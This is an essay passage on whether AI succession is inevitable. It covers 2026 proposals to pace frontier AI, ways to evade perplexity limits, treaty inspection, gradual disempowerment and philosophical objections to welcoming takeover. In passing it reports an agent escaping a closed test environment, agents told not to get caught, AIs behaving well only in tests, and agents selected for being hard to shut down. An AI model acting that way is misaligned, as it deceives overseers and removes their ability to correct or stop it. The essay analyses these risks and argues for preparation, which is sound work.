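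Many of the people who build AI want a way to slow down. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI research. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The Decoder pointed out that they were asking for the ability to brake, not for a stop. That month, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had called in writing for regulation of the most advanced AI.

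The signatures are better evidence of what the obstacle is than of whether anyone can overcome it. People who say they would slow down if their rivals did are describing the first version of the example, in which an agreement needs little more than trust. But they might behave differently if a rival actually stopped.

### The proposals of 30 November 2026

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies needed to slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had slowed down a little, delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that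 make up a trained model) from theft.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, lists five measures that Anthropic's CEO wants in American law: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and control of the overall pace. The speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve later ones. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day wait.

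Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build AI safely. The first is a good reason not to pause alone, but it doesn't count against a pause that those states join. The other two are reasons not to want a pause, much like Musk's remark that people shouldn't press a stop button even if they had one. None of the three shows that a joint pause is infeasible. According to Axios, Anthropic had called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause. The two positions are compatible if the company wants to be able to pause in an emergency but hopes it won't have to.

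In the comments on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. If a company thinks AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well when it builds AI quickly, and only 60 per cent when a rival does, then by its own estimate dropping out makes a good outcome less likely. The conclusion follows from those numbers, but every company can believe it is the most careful, and at most one can be right. If all five companies reason this way, each will keep racing because it believes the other four are more dangerous.

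Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. It gives keeping people in control as a reason to limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. An agreement without those terms won't hold if a developer can gain by racing ahead while others hold back.

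These proposals are modest evidence that a deal is possible, because an offer to slow down if everyone else does requires no sacrifice until somebody accepts it. Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a closed test environment. Anthropic's delay was also a sacrifice, if the company really would have trained the model in those weeks. Another LessWrong commenter, Archimedes, wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and moved on to the next stage of work. Outsiders couldn't tell, including rivals who were deciding whether to match the delay.

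### A limit on perplexity

OpenAI suggests measuring perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives a probability of one in four to the word that actually comes next has a perplexity of 4. With a probability of one in three, its perplexity would be 3, so lower is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed using the measure to compare developers and published OpenAI's scores, although he knew they would show competitors where the company stood. On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer answered with his company's figures. The exchange was small, but trust between competitors has to begin in roughly this way, with one side revealing something its rivals want to know and another then doing the same.

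The companies may also have little time to agree. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. At the new rate, developers would reach a limit set 0.08 below the best model's loss in about six months, compared with more than three and a half years at the old rate.

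A limit on pre-training perplexity would also be easy to evade. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives every word containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite and it would comply with any limit, even though it could be extremely capable. Auditors would spot this trick, but they would need to read the training methods and data to catch subtler ones.

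Developers could also obey the limit and still improve their models through reinforcement learning, which they use after pretraining to teach skills such as writing code. Perplexity doesn't measure the effects of this training. Kaplan (2026) lists this as a drawback of the measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and argues that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that further training could already turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter AIs despite the limit.

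They also worry about an overhang, meaning progress that builds up unused. Researchers would keep finding better methods while the limit was in force, and a company that broke the agreement could use them all at once. The AI Futures Project, where they work, still favours the proposal. An overhang does harm only if the later burst of progress outweighs the time gained, and companies might lift the limits gradually or never. There is also no standard at present, and a flawed one can be improved once it exists.

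### How much time the delays buy

The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's postponement of one training run will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The delay is so short because Anthropic carried on with the rest of its research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

Waiting before using new models would do more. In Lifland's modelling, if developers waited 14 days after each advance, AI able to do nearly all office work would arrive about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found similar delays for superintelligence, of 37 days from a 14-day wait and 126 days from a 60-day wait. The effect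 is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Amodei had hoped to gain "an extra year or two". In these results, waiting after each new model postpones superintelligence by a little over twice the length of each wait. If that ratio held for longer waits, which it may not, gaining a year would require waiting nearly six months each time.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants the race to stop, had compared it to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50. After the November essay, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison.

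Together, these estimates are good evidence for weak inevitability. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic gave up a lot to postpone the danger by only a few days. But the estimates don't support strong inevitability, because they measure the effect of one company slowing down slightly and can't be used to predict the effect of a limit on all companies.

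### What inspectors would look for

Plans for a treaty mostly start with chips, which inspectors can count. Governments would record each advanced chip as it left the factory and keep the chips in declared data centres. Inspectors would visit these sites, check what the chips were doing, and look for undeclared data centres by tracking purchases and electricity use. Spies and whistleblowers could also expose secret projects. The inspection agency that OpenAI proposed in 2023 would work in much the same way.

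How well this works depends on how much computing power a dangerous model needs. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Say that a chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and manages 40 per cent of that in practice. Reaching 10²⁶ would take it

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds

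or nearly 8,000 years. About 32,000 chips could do it in three months, and with cooling they would use roughly 45 megawatts, as much as 37,000 American homes. A site like that is hard to hide from a country with satellites. But if the limit had to be a hundred times lower, 320 chips would be enough to break it in the same time. They would fill about forty servers, which would fit in an ordinary warehouse.

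A treaty might well have to lower its limit on computing power a hundredfold. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, the limit would have to fall that far in a little over four years to keep restricting the same abilities. The cost of running AI models is falling even faster, by about 13-fold a year for a given benchmark score, according to a September 2026 estimate by the research group Epoch AI. That estimate doesn't cover training, but it matters if somebody steals or publishes a dangerous model. OpenAI has warned that models from around the world, including open ones that anyone can download, will increasingly approach the abilities of today's most advanced models.

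One answer, from the AI Futures Project, is to limit research as well by capping the computing power that companies may spend on developing better AI, leaving the rest for serving customers. Inspectors would then have to know what the chips were doing as well as how many there were, which would require access to companies' most valuable secrets. They would also find it hard to police ideas that researchers can test on a few chips or work out on a whiteboard. Sutton's and Verdon's fear that a strong authority would abuse its power is a reason to oppose such rules, but it doesn't show that nobody could enforce them.

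Whether a treaty deters cheating depends as much on how quickly a secret project could succeed as on the size of the prize. If inspectors have a 20 per cent chance each month of discovering a secret project, the chance that it stays hidden for *n* months is 0.8ⁿ, which is 51 per cent for three months and about 11 per cent for ten. If the prize is worth 20, as in the earlier example, inspectors have to catch eight cheats in nine, so a treaty would deter cheating only if a secret project needed at least about ten months to succeed. Every advance that shortens the project makes the same inspectors less useful. This is probably the best argument for strong inevitability, and it implies that an agreement becomes harder to enforce the longer governments wait.

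### Washington and Beijing

The American government has mostly preferred to let the companies regulate themselves. Trump called the September accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to Basu. The one-page accord calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and leaves open the possibility of later laws.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed slowing it. A slowdown that kept every company in its present position would suit the leader best, which gives the others a reason to distrust the offer. Karpf also denies that anything about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies can profitably do. Washington has shown that it can act when it wants to, twice restricting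 or delaying access to frontier models in about five weeks in the early summer of 2026, according to Axios. Lotz reported that calls for new restrictions are growing as the balance of power in Washington is about to shift. The government's opposition is a serious obstacle to a treaty this year, but it is poor evidence of what the government will accept over the next ten years.

China is the harder problem. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months, so a slowdown without China could last only about that long before Chinese developers caught up. He wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls on chips. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. The export controls could help with a deal, since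 Washington could offer to relax them in return for inspections. But they also push China to make chips that no foreign government can count.

Amodei mentions that the White House has arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. It is a small step that doesn't itself limit AI, but an agreement to limit AI would need such a hotline.

Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so it would probably require a deal with China. He recommends that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. Under his plan, if China seemed determined to race anyway, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

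In the two-developer example, each developer chooses only once, so pausing first is a very bad choice if the other races. But governments can watch each other and change course. If the United States paused with an eight-month lead and China took two months to refuse a deal, the United States would have used a quarter of its lead to find out whether a deal was possible.

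## Whether the most intelligent party ends up in power

Even if every attempt at an agreement failed and somebody built superintelligence, AI wouldn't necessarily rule. Sutton claims it would because power goes to the most intelligent, which is the last of the four steps he gave Patel. Musk and Levandowski reach the same conclusion by comparing humans with animals. Musk told Axios that once humans became much smarter than chimpanzees and other primates, they "pushed all the other ones into a very small habitat".

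Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people do. Comparing humans with chimpanzees, gorillas and tigers provides only one piece of evidence about whether intelligence brings power, because the same species wins each time. Humans also have language, clever hands and a habit of working in large groups, so it's hard to say how much of their success they owe to individual intelligence.

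### Selection among AIs

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) offers a better defence of the premise than the comparison with chimpanzees. Hendrycks points out that natural selection needs only three conditions, none of which requires DNA: individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Web browsers went through something similar when users abandoned Internet Explorer for Chrome, and Microsoft later built its own browser on the technology behind Chrome.

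AI agents are likely to meet all three conditions for natural selection. Companies will give them different goals, base new agents on old ones and copy whichever perform best. Hendrycks worries that this process will reward agents willing to break the law. One company might tell its agent never to break the law, while a less careful one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it.

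Suppose 1 per cent of agents follow the looser instruction, and with each new version they spread 10 per cent faster than the rest. They will catch up with the others after *n* versions, where

1.1ⁿ = 99, so *n* ≈ 48

With a new version every week, that takes about eleven months. At the pace of human generations it would take about 1,200 years.

Hendrycks calls such AI agents selfish in the biologist's sense, meaning that they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. Selection would also favour agents that are hard to switch off. If a company can remove one agent in an afternoon but relies on another to run its payroll, it is more likely to keep the second when it cuts its budget.

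By the same calculation, law-breaking agents would dwindle if courts fined companies so heavily that those agents spread 10 per cent more slowly than the rest. Hendrycks accepts this and presents the spread of such agents as a danger that people should prevent. He suggests better training objectives, an "artificial conscience" (a separate module that blocks harmful actions), inspection of the networks' inner workings, and regulation. He thinks each measure has gaps, but that several together might stop most of what gets through any one.

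His argument also supports a slightly different claim from Sutton's premise. It gives a reason to think AIs could crowd people out, but not that the most intelligent AI would end up in charge. Selection favors whatever gets copied most, and a less intelligent AI may be copied more if it is cheaper.

### A firm that has to delegate

People could also lose power without any AI breaking a rule. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well mainly because they need human work and thought. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national output goes to workers. If AI did the work, workers would earn less, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want.

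Suppose two freight brokers each charge $100 for a job that costs them $95. One lets an AI choose the hauliers and set prices without waiting for a manager, which cuts its cost to $91. That broker lowers its price to $94 and still makes $3. The other has to match that price and loses $1 on every job.

1. The slower firm hands the routine decisions to an AI but has a manager approve each one.
2. The manager hardly ever changes anything, and waiting for approval costs money, so the firm stops asking.
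3. The firm sees no reason to train new managers, and young people see no reason to learn the trade.
4. The owners can still order the firm to take its decisions back, but nobody there knows how to make them, and its costs would return to at least $95.

The firm's owners still own it and may be richer than before. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but have less and less say. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a shorter path to the same outcome, in which AI spreads because it is capable, displaces people from their jobs and leaves them unable to pay for what they need to survive.

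*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with autonomous agents. If those teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects human values less well, more and more of the economy's important work will reflect those values less well, even though every team includes a person.

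The broker faces a coordination problem. A law requiring every broker to keep a human in charge of prices would remove the disadvantage of doing so. Kulveit and colleagues favour such rules but expect them to be mostly stopgaps, because firms would look for ways around them and countries without them would grow richer. This is a good reason to expect the rules to be hard to maintain, and it supports weak inevitability.

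### Taxes, soldiers and ideas

Governments need people too. They tax wages, so they benefit from having healthy and educated workers. They also need soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. If AI companies paid most of the tax and machines did most of the policing, a government could ignore its citizens at much less risk. It might also have little choice about using the machines. Hendrycks imagines commanders who see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of autonomous weapons, but certain defeat without them.

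Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to those of oil states, which depend less on their citizens because they can live on oil revenue. But Norway gets much of its public revenue from oil and gas and is among the most democratic countries in the world. It was a democracy before it found the oil, so institutions from a time when the state needed its people can last for decades after it needs them less. Similarly, most pensioners pay fairly little tax and are too old to fight in a war, yet governments take great care to avoid angering them. However, Norway's police and the people who count pensioners' votes are still human, and neither example shows what would happen if AI replaced them.

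Culture depends on human minds, so an idea that harms the people who hold it usually limits its own spread. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and now have only a few. An idea that AIs could pass on to each other wouldn't have this limit. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example, "Sydney", an emotionally volatile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. People posted their conversations with it, those posts became training data, and a few lines of prompting can now get other companies' models to adopt the same character.

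These losses could reinforce each other. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everybody an income, this would replace lost wages, but people would then rely on a government that no longer relied on them. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. They also say that people can still intervene, with measures ranging from taxes on AI revenue to AI delegates that would argue for their owners' interests.

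Kulveit and colleagues' scenario assumes that AI keeps improving throughout. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies this as an assumption they share. The assumption is a large one, because people losing their jobs could still vote and strike. Kulveit and colleagues' best answer is that a booming economy could hide people's loss of influence until their votes and strikes no longer mattered much.

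### Extermination and control

In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas raised the best-known objection with Sutton in person. According to Rifat, Agüera y Arcas said that people who fear extermination by smarter beings forget that there are "virtually zero instances" of it in history. Sutton agreed and said he was looking for approaches that avoid dominance.

This claim is wrong about animals. Between 1888 and 1909 the Tasmanian government paid bounties on more than 2,000 thylacines, dog-sized marsupial predators, and the last known one died in a zoo in 1936. The first people to settle New Zealand ate the moa, a giant flightless bird, to extinction within about two centuries.

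The role of intelligence in the loss of other human species is harder to judge. Several human species were alive 100,000 years ago, and only ours is left. Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans spreading across Europe. Their brains were about as large as ours, and nobody knows whether they were less intelligent. They lived in small, scattered groups that bad luck could easily have wiped out. Some of them also had children with modern humans, which is why most people outside Africa carry a little Neanderthal DNA.

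In his conversation with Patel, Sutton wondered whether people today might be like "the Neanderthals that give rise to Homo sapiens". Neanderthals were a separate branch rather than an ancestor of *Homo sapiens*. They lived at the same time and then vanished, so they are a better example of what worries Patel than of parents who can be proud of their offspring.

A more intelligent party can also hold power over others without exterminating them. Chimpanzees still exist, but they have no say in which forests people cut down. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites Bales (2024), who distinguishes three ways AI could disempower people: actively ruling them, weakening their ability to get what they want, or playing the key role in deciding humanity's future. All three could happen even if Agüera y Arcas is right about extermination.

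His other point, that people tend to confuse intelligence with dominance, weakens the premise more. Primates compete for rank, so humans may naturally assume that anything intelligent would want to be in charge. An AI could be extremely intelligent and have no such wish, unless training or competition gave it one.

### The cleverest people

Power does not simply follow intelligence. Elon Musk holds more than 80 per cent of the voting shares in SpaceX, according to The Economist. An engineer who understood rockets better than he does could not outvote him, and becoming more intelligent would not give the engineer any more votes.

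In his interview with Patel, Musk himself gave an example of intelligence not bringing power. He said that Nazi Germany put Wernher von Braun, one of the greatest rocket engineers, on death row for wanting to go to the Moon instead of making weapons. The Gestapo did arrest von Braun in 1944. He was probably cleverer than his guards, but they were able to hold him until he was released because the rocket programme needed him. Musk said that people "stuck in some system" do their physics within it.

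An AI in a data centre might be in much the same position. Its owners would have the law on their side and would control its power supply. They would also have designed it, an advantage chimpanzees never had over humans, and would choose what it learns and which bank accounts it can use.

Musk could answer that the gap in intelligence between von Braun and his guards was tiny compared with the one he expects between AI and people. Hendrycks notes that computer chips operate at least a million times faster than neurons. An AI that could use all of that speed would have about eleven days to think for every second that passed, and it could also copy itself.

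Design is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Hendrycks observes that researchers used to talk about "designing" AIs and now talk about "steering" them, because modern systems learn things on their own that their makers didn't foresee. He adds that an AI might behave well only in tests. Volkswagen's engineers programmed cars to do something similar, cutting emissions whenever they detected an inspection.

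Ownership and law also depend on someone to enforce them. A share certificate gives Musk control of SpaceX because judges would uphold it and police would carry out the judges' orders. If AIs did those jobs, it would give him only as much control as the AIs allowed. Kulveit and colleagues mention England's landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Although its members kept their titles and often their houses, the example suggests that owning the old sources of wealth isn't enough to keep power when new ones grow quickly.

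### Hinton's baby

Geoffrey Hinton expects the smarter party to end up in power. In 2023 he said it was quite conceivable that humanity was "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence", according to MIT Sloan. Later that year, he guessed that AIs "will take over" but said he hoped he was wrong, according to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*.

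By August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton had found one exception in a baby's influence over its mother, the only example he knows of a less intelligent being swaying a more intelligent one (Fortune, 2025). He therefore proposed giving AI a "maternal instinct" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said (Entrepreneur). He added that he didn't know how to build such an instinct.

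Hendrycks describes another example. The lancet liver fluke, a parasitic worm, gets inside an ant and makes it climb a blade of grass, even though the ant is the more intelligent of the two. A grazing animal then eats them both, and the fluke reaches the liver it needs.

The baby and the fluke both succeed because evolution put something inside the more intelligent party that the mother or the ant can't easily remove. Developers could in principle do the same by giving an AI a lasting concern for people before it is capable enough to resist. But evolution took millions of years and many failures to do this. Unlike a mother, a superintelligent AI might also be able to rewrite its own motives.

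A baby's power is also quite limited. It can wake its mother at night, but it doesn't choose where they live. Hinton's plan would therefore keep humans safe without putting them in charge. When an infant inherits a company, trustees run it, and a court can remove them if they steal from it. This protection depends on other adults rather than on affection, and humanity would have no equivalent unless some AIs could reliably police the rest.

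### Measuring lost influence

In several recent papers, researchers try to measure how people lose influence to AI, mostly on a small scale. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) cites the case of endoscopists who used AI for 12 weeks to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. When the AI was taken away, their detection rate was 21 per cent lower than before, a drop, for example, from 28 patients in every hundred to about 22.

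The paper's model assumes that learning requires both some existing skill and practice, and that people forget what they don't use, so someone who has forgotten enough can't recover just by practising again. In the model, people keep their skills until AI capability reaches about 0.85 on the paper's scale, then lose them abruptly. Doing 20 per cent of tasks without AI preserves most of the skill, and occasional AI breakdowns also help because they force people to practise.

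The threshold comes from the assumptions, so it may not exist in a real hospital. People can also lose a skill without losing power. A defence minister who can't fly a jet still commands the air force. But the minister relies on officers who can tell a good plan from a bad one, and if nobody can do that any more, the right to reject the AI's plan gives the minister little control.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) proposes an index for one person who relies on an AI adviser:

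index = what the person could have achieved alone − what the person can now expect

The paper judges both by the goals the person started with. Suppose an investor could have made $60,000 alone but can now expect only $45,000 because the adviser favors its maker's funds, a loss of $15,000. If the advice were good and she could expect $80,000, the index would be minus $20,000 and she would appear to have gained, even if she could no longer invest without help. It therefore matters that the paper also models what she could still secure by her own choices, which shrinks as the adviser's influence grows. An externally set cap on that influence limits the damage.

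Measures of humanity's influence as a whole are cruder. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a scale from 0 (no meaningful human influence) to 1 (strong influence), and acknowledges that the scale doesn't settle how that influence is shared. A high score could describe a world in which a few dozen people instruct the AIs and everyone else does as they are told. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures that statisticians could count, such as the share of major company decisions that AIs make. Nobody yet has data over a long enough period to show that human influence is heading for zero.

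### What the premise needs

Chess programs have been better than the world champion for about twenty years and have gained no power. They are too narrow to be a fair test of superintelligence, but they show that a program can win without wanting anything. To take power because they are more intelligent, AIs would need aims of their own beyond the tasks people set them. Sutton doesn't mention such aims in his fourth step, but Hendrycks gives reasons to think that competition could produce them.

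People would also have to lose the means to overrule the AIs. A client can hire a solicitor who knows far more law, follow her advice for years and still dismiss her. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes a similar point, that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the goals and the rules. It counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it.

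In gradual disempowerment, people lose those means even if the AIs want nothing for themselves. Every AI could do exactly what its company asked while nobody could change the direction of the whole economy. That would be a disaster for human control, but nobody would hold power, so it would be odd to say that the most intelligent party had taken it.

Even Musk, who doesn't expect people to control a far more intelligent AI, thinks they can try to give it good values. If they succeed, what the machine does with power isn't determined by its intelligence. People would decide much of that beforehand, while they could still choose what to build and what to connect it to.

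## Whether a certain outcome should be welcomed

Even if no treaty could restrain AI developers, power does go to the most intelligent, and AI will therefore take over from people whatever anyone does, it doesn't follow that people should welcome this or even stand aside. Philosophers have pointed out for nearly 300 years that concluding "we should welcome it" from "it will happen" requires a further reason.

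### Hume, Huxley, Moore and Popper

The Scottish philosopher David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740) that moral writers would discuss what is true of God or human affairs, then suddenly start saying what people ought to do. He called the change "imperceptible" and thought the writers owed their readers a reason for it. Villagers who learn that a river will flood their village can't conclude from that alone whether to welcome the flood. Once they add that a flood would be bad, they have a reason to build a wall.

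AI succession could be inevitable without being good. An advocate could connect the two claims with the premise that whatever is bound to happen is good, but few people would defend that premise after considering floods, which can be both inevitable and harmful.

Thomas Henry Huxley, a zoologist and prominent defender of Darwin, addressed a broader version of the same idea in his 1893 Oxford lecture, *Evolution and Ethics*. Some of his contemporaries thought that evolution showed people how to live. Huxley replied that the "fittest" are only the organisms that suit their surroundings. If the northern hemisphere froze again, he said, the fittest plants might be lichens and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red. He concluded that moral progress depends not on imitating the cosmic process, "still less in running away from it, but in combating it".

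Huxley thought life on Earth would one day pass its peak and decline. In an introduction he added a year later, he compared civilisation to a walled garden that wild plants will take back as soon as the gardener stops work. He thought people should keep gardening anyway. He therefore granted that defeat was close to inevitable but still rejected the conclusion that people should accept it.

His argument applies to Sutton's four stages of the universe, in which designed things follow life as life followed planets. If people should welcome a stage because it comes next, they should also welcome the time after the last star burns out, which comes after all four.

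In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore criticised Herbert Spencer, the most famous of the evolutionary moralists. Moore thought Spencer failed to distinguish calling conduct "more evolved" from calling it better. Moore's test was to ask whether more evolved conduct is better. If the two terms meant the same thing, the question would be as silly as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried, and it plainly isn't. Some philosophers reject the test because people could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, and it was. But chemists had to show that it was, and anyone who thinks that more evolved minds are better minds has to show that too. Moore noted that Spencer also argued that more evolved conduct produces more pleasure. That is a claim about value, but it makes pleasure the thing that matters, and evolution only a way of getting it. Moore's test raises the same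 problem for Verdon's measure of progress, because people can sensibly ask whether a civilisation that uses more energy is a better one.

Karl Popper came closest to describing the step from expecting an outcome to accepting it. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he discussed people who expect the working class to win and adopt its morality for that reason. He called this "moral futurism", the doctrine that future might is right. Popper answered that adopting the winners' standards is itself a moral decision, which a forecast cannot settle.

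The question was urgent for Karl Popper, who decided to write *The Open Society and Its Enemies* on the day in March 1938 when he heard that Hitler had invaded Austria. Two years later the American writer Anne Morrow Lindbergh published a bestseller called *The Wave of the Future*. She thought the dictatorships were only scum on the surface of a deeper change that nobody could fight. Her forecast looks poor now, but readers who objected to fascism in 1940 would have been just as right to object if Germany had won.

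### The idle argument

A much older argument leads people to passivity rather than approval. Ancient philosophers called it the idle argument, and Cicero recorded it in *On Fate*.

1. If it is your fate to recover from this illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If it is your fate not to recover, you won't, whether or not you call a doctor.
3. One or the other is your fate.
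4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Chrysippus, who ran the Stoic school in Athens in the third century BC, firmly believed in fate but still thought this a bad argument. He replied that some outcomes are fated only together with the actions that bring them about. If the wrestler Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, it doesn't follow that he will wrestle whether or not he has an opponent. Likewise, you may be fated to recover from an illness because you are fated to call the doctor.

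The mistake is in the words "whether or not". Suppose a patient has a 90 per cent chance of recovering if she calls a doctor and a 30 per cent chance if she doesn't. A friend who knows the patient always calls would be right to forecast 90 per cent, but 60 of those percentage points depend on the call.

Some forecasters may be certain of AI succession only because they are sure that companies will keep building more capable AI. They haven't shown that succession would happen even if companies stopped, as the inevitability premise requires. An engineer who reasons that she may as well help build the AI because it is coming anyway is using the idle argument, and she may be one of the people the forecast depends on.

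Chrysippus also allowed that some things are fated however people act, such as the day of Socrates' death. Even if AI succession is fated in this way, and doesn't depend on people's actions as Milo's wrestling match did, only what the forecast includes is fixed, and "AI will take over" includes very little. It has no date, and Sutton says only "eventually". It also leaves open whether the successors will be machines or altered people, and what will happen to the 8.3 billion people now alive.

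These details matter a great deal to those people. If they could put off succession by ten years, they would have

8.3 billion × 10 = 83 billion

more person-years of running their own affairs. Whether the delay would be a gain depends on what the successor is like. About 60 million people die each year, and if a kindly AI could save most of them, ten years of waiting would cost several hundred million lives. If the AI would kill everybody, the delay would be almost pure gain. People can argue about those estimates, and about how much self-government is worth, but the inevitability of succession settles none of it. To rule out delay as well, an advocate would have to show that succession of a particular kind is bound to arrive at a particular time, and neither Sutton nor Schmidhuber nor any of the founders has tried to show that.

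### What people do about death

Death is the obvious comparison, since it is far more certain than AI succession and people have had a long time to think about it. Life expectancy at birth in the United States has risen from about 47 years in 1900 to about 79 now, and most people would call that a great success even though everyone still dies. A murderer can't defend himself by saying that the victim would have died anyway. People who have fully accepted that they will die still wear seat belts, write wills, and care strongly about whether they die at home or in hospital.

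A reader who commented on *The Memetics of AI Successionism* thought that people cope with death in three ways and would probably cope with AI similarly. They decide that it is inevitable and so not worth fighting, avoid the subject, or persuade themselves that it is good. To illustrate the third, the reader borrowed an example from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said that people hit on the head with a baseball bat every week would start to say it built character. The reader considered all three responses comforting distortions.

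Another commenter objected that death is almost certainly coming, so accepting that fact is accurate, and not even very comforting. This seems right, but deciding that an inevitable outcome is good requires a different sort of evidence, and a person who has no alternative is badly placed to judge it. The audiences who told Minsky that human lives were already long enough may have meant it, but they had never had the option of a longer life.

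The comparison with death makes accepting AI succession seem more justified than it is, in two ways. First, nobody can be as sure of succession as of death, because everyone born before about 1900 has died, while no species has yet been replaced by its machines. Second, a dying person usually leaves others behind. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that much of what people care about, such as looking for a cure for cancer, would lose its point if they knew that humanity would end soon after them. Someone may be calm about dying because other people will still be here. Sutton or Moravec could reply that the AIs will still be here, but this is the argument that AIs are humanity's offspring, which needs its own defence.

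### The best case for acceptance

A more modest argument for acceptance is largely convincing. Most philosophers agree that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. If nothing could prevent succession, nobody does wrong by failing to prevent it, and a parent who keeps teaching piano and ignores AI policy has no reason to feel guilty.

Futile resistance can also do harm or waste effort. A government that bombed another country's data centres to stop something unstoppable would have killed people for nothing. A campaigner who spent twenty years on a hopeless ban could have spent them on making the outcome better. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) opens with the Serenity Prayer, in which the speaker sensibly asks for serenity to accept what can't be changed and courage to change what can.

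People board up their windows, buy tinned food and move patients out of seaside hospitals because they accept that a hurricane is coming, but nobody thinks they should also be glad about it. Preparing for AI succession might similarly mean training AIs to care about people, or setting up legal protections while human courts still have the power to do so.

A town that could delay a hurricane by a week would do so to have more time to prepare. If preparation is what makes acceptance reasonable, the argument supports slowing AI down wherever possible. Verdon and the founders of Mechanize want people to develop AI faster. They need some reason beyond the futility of resistance, because a delay can be useful even if prevention is hopeless.

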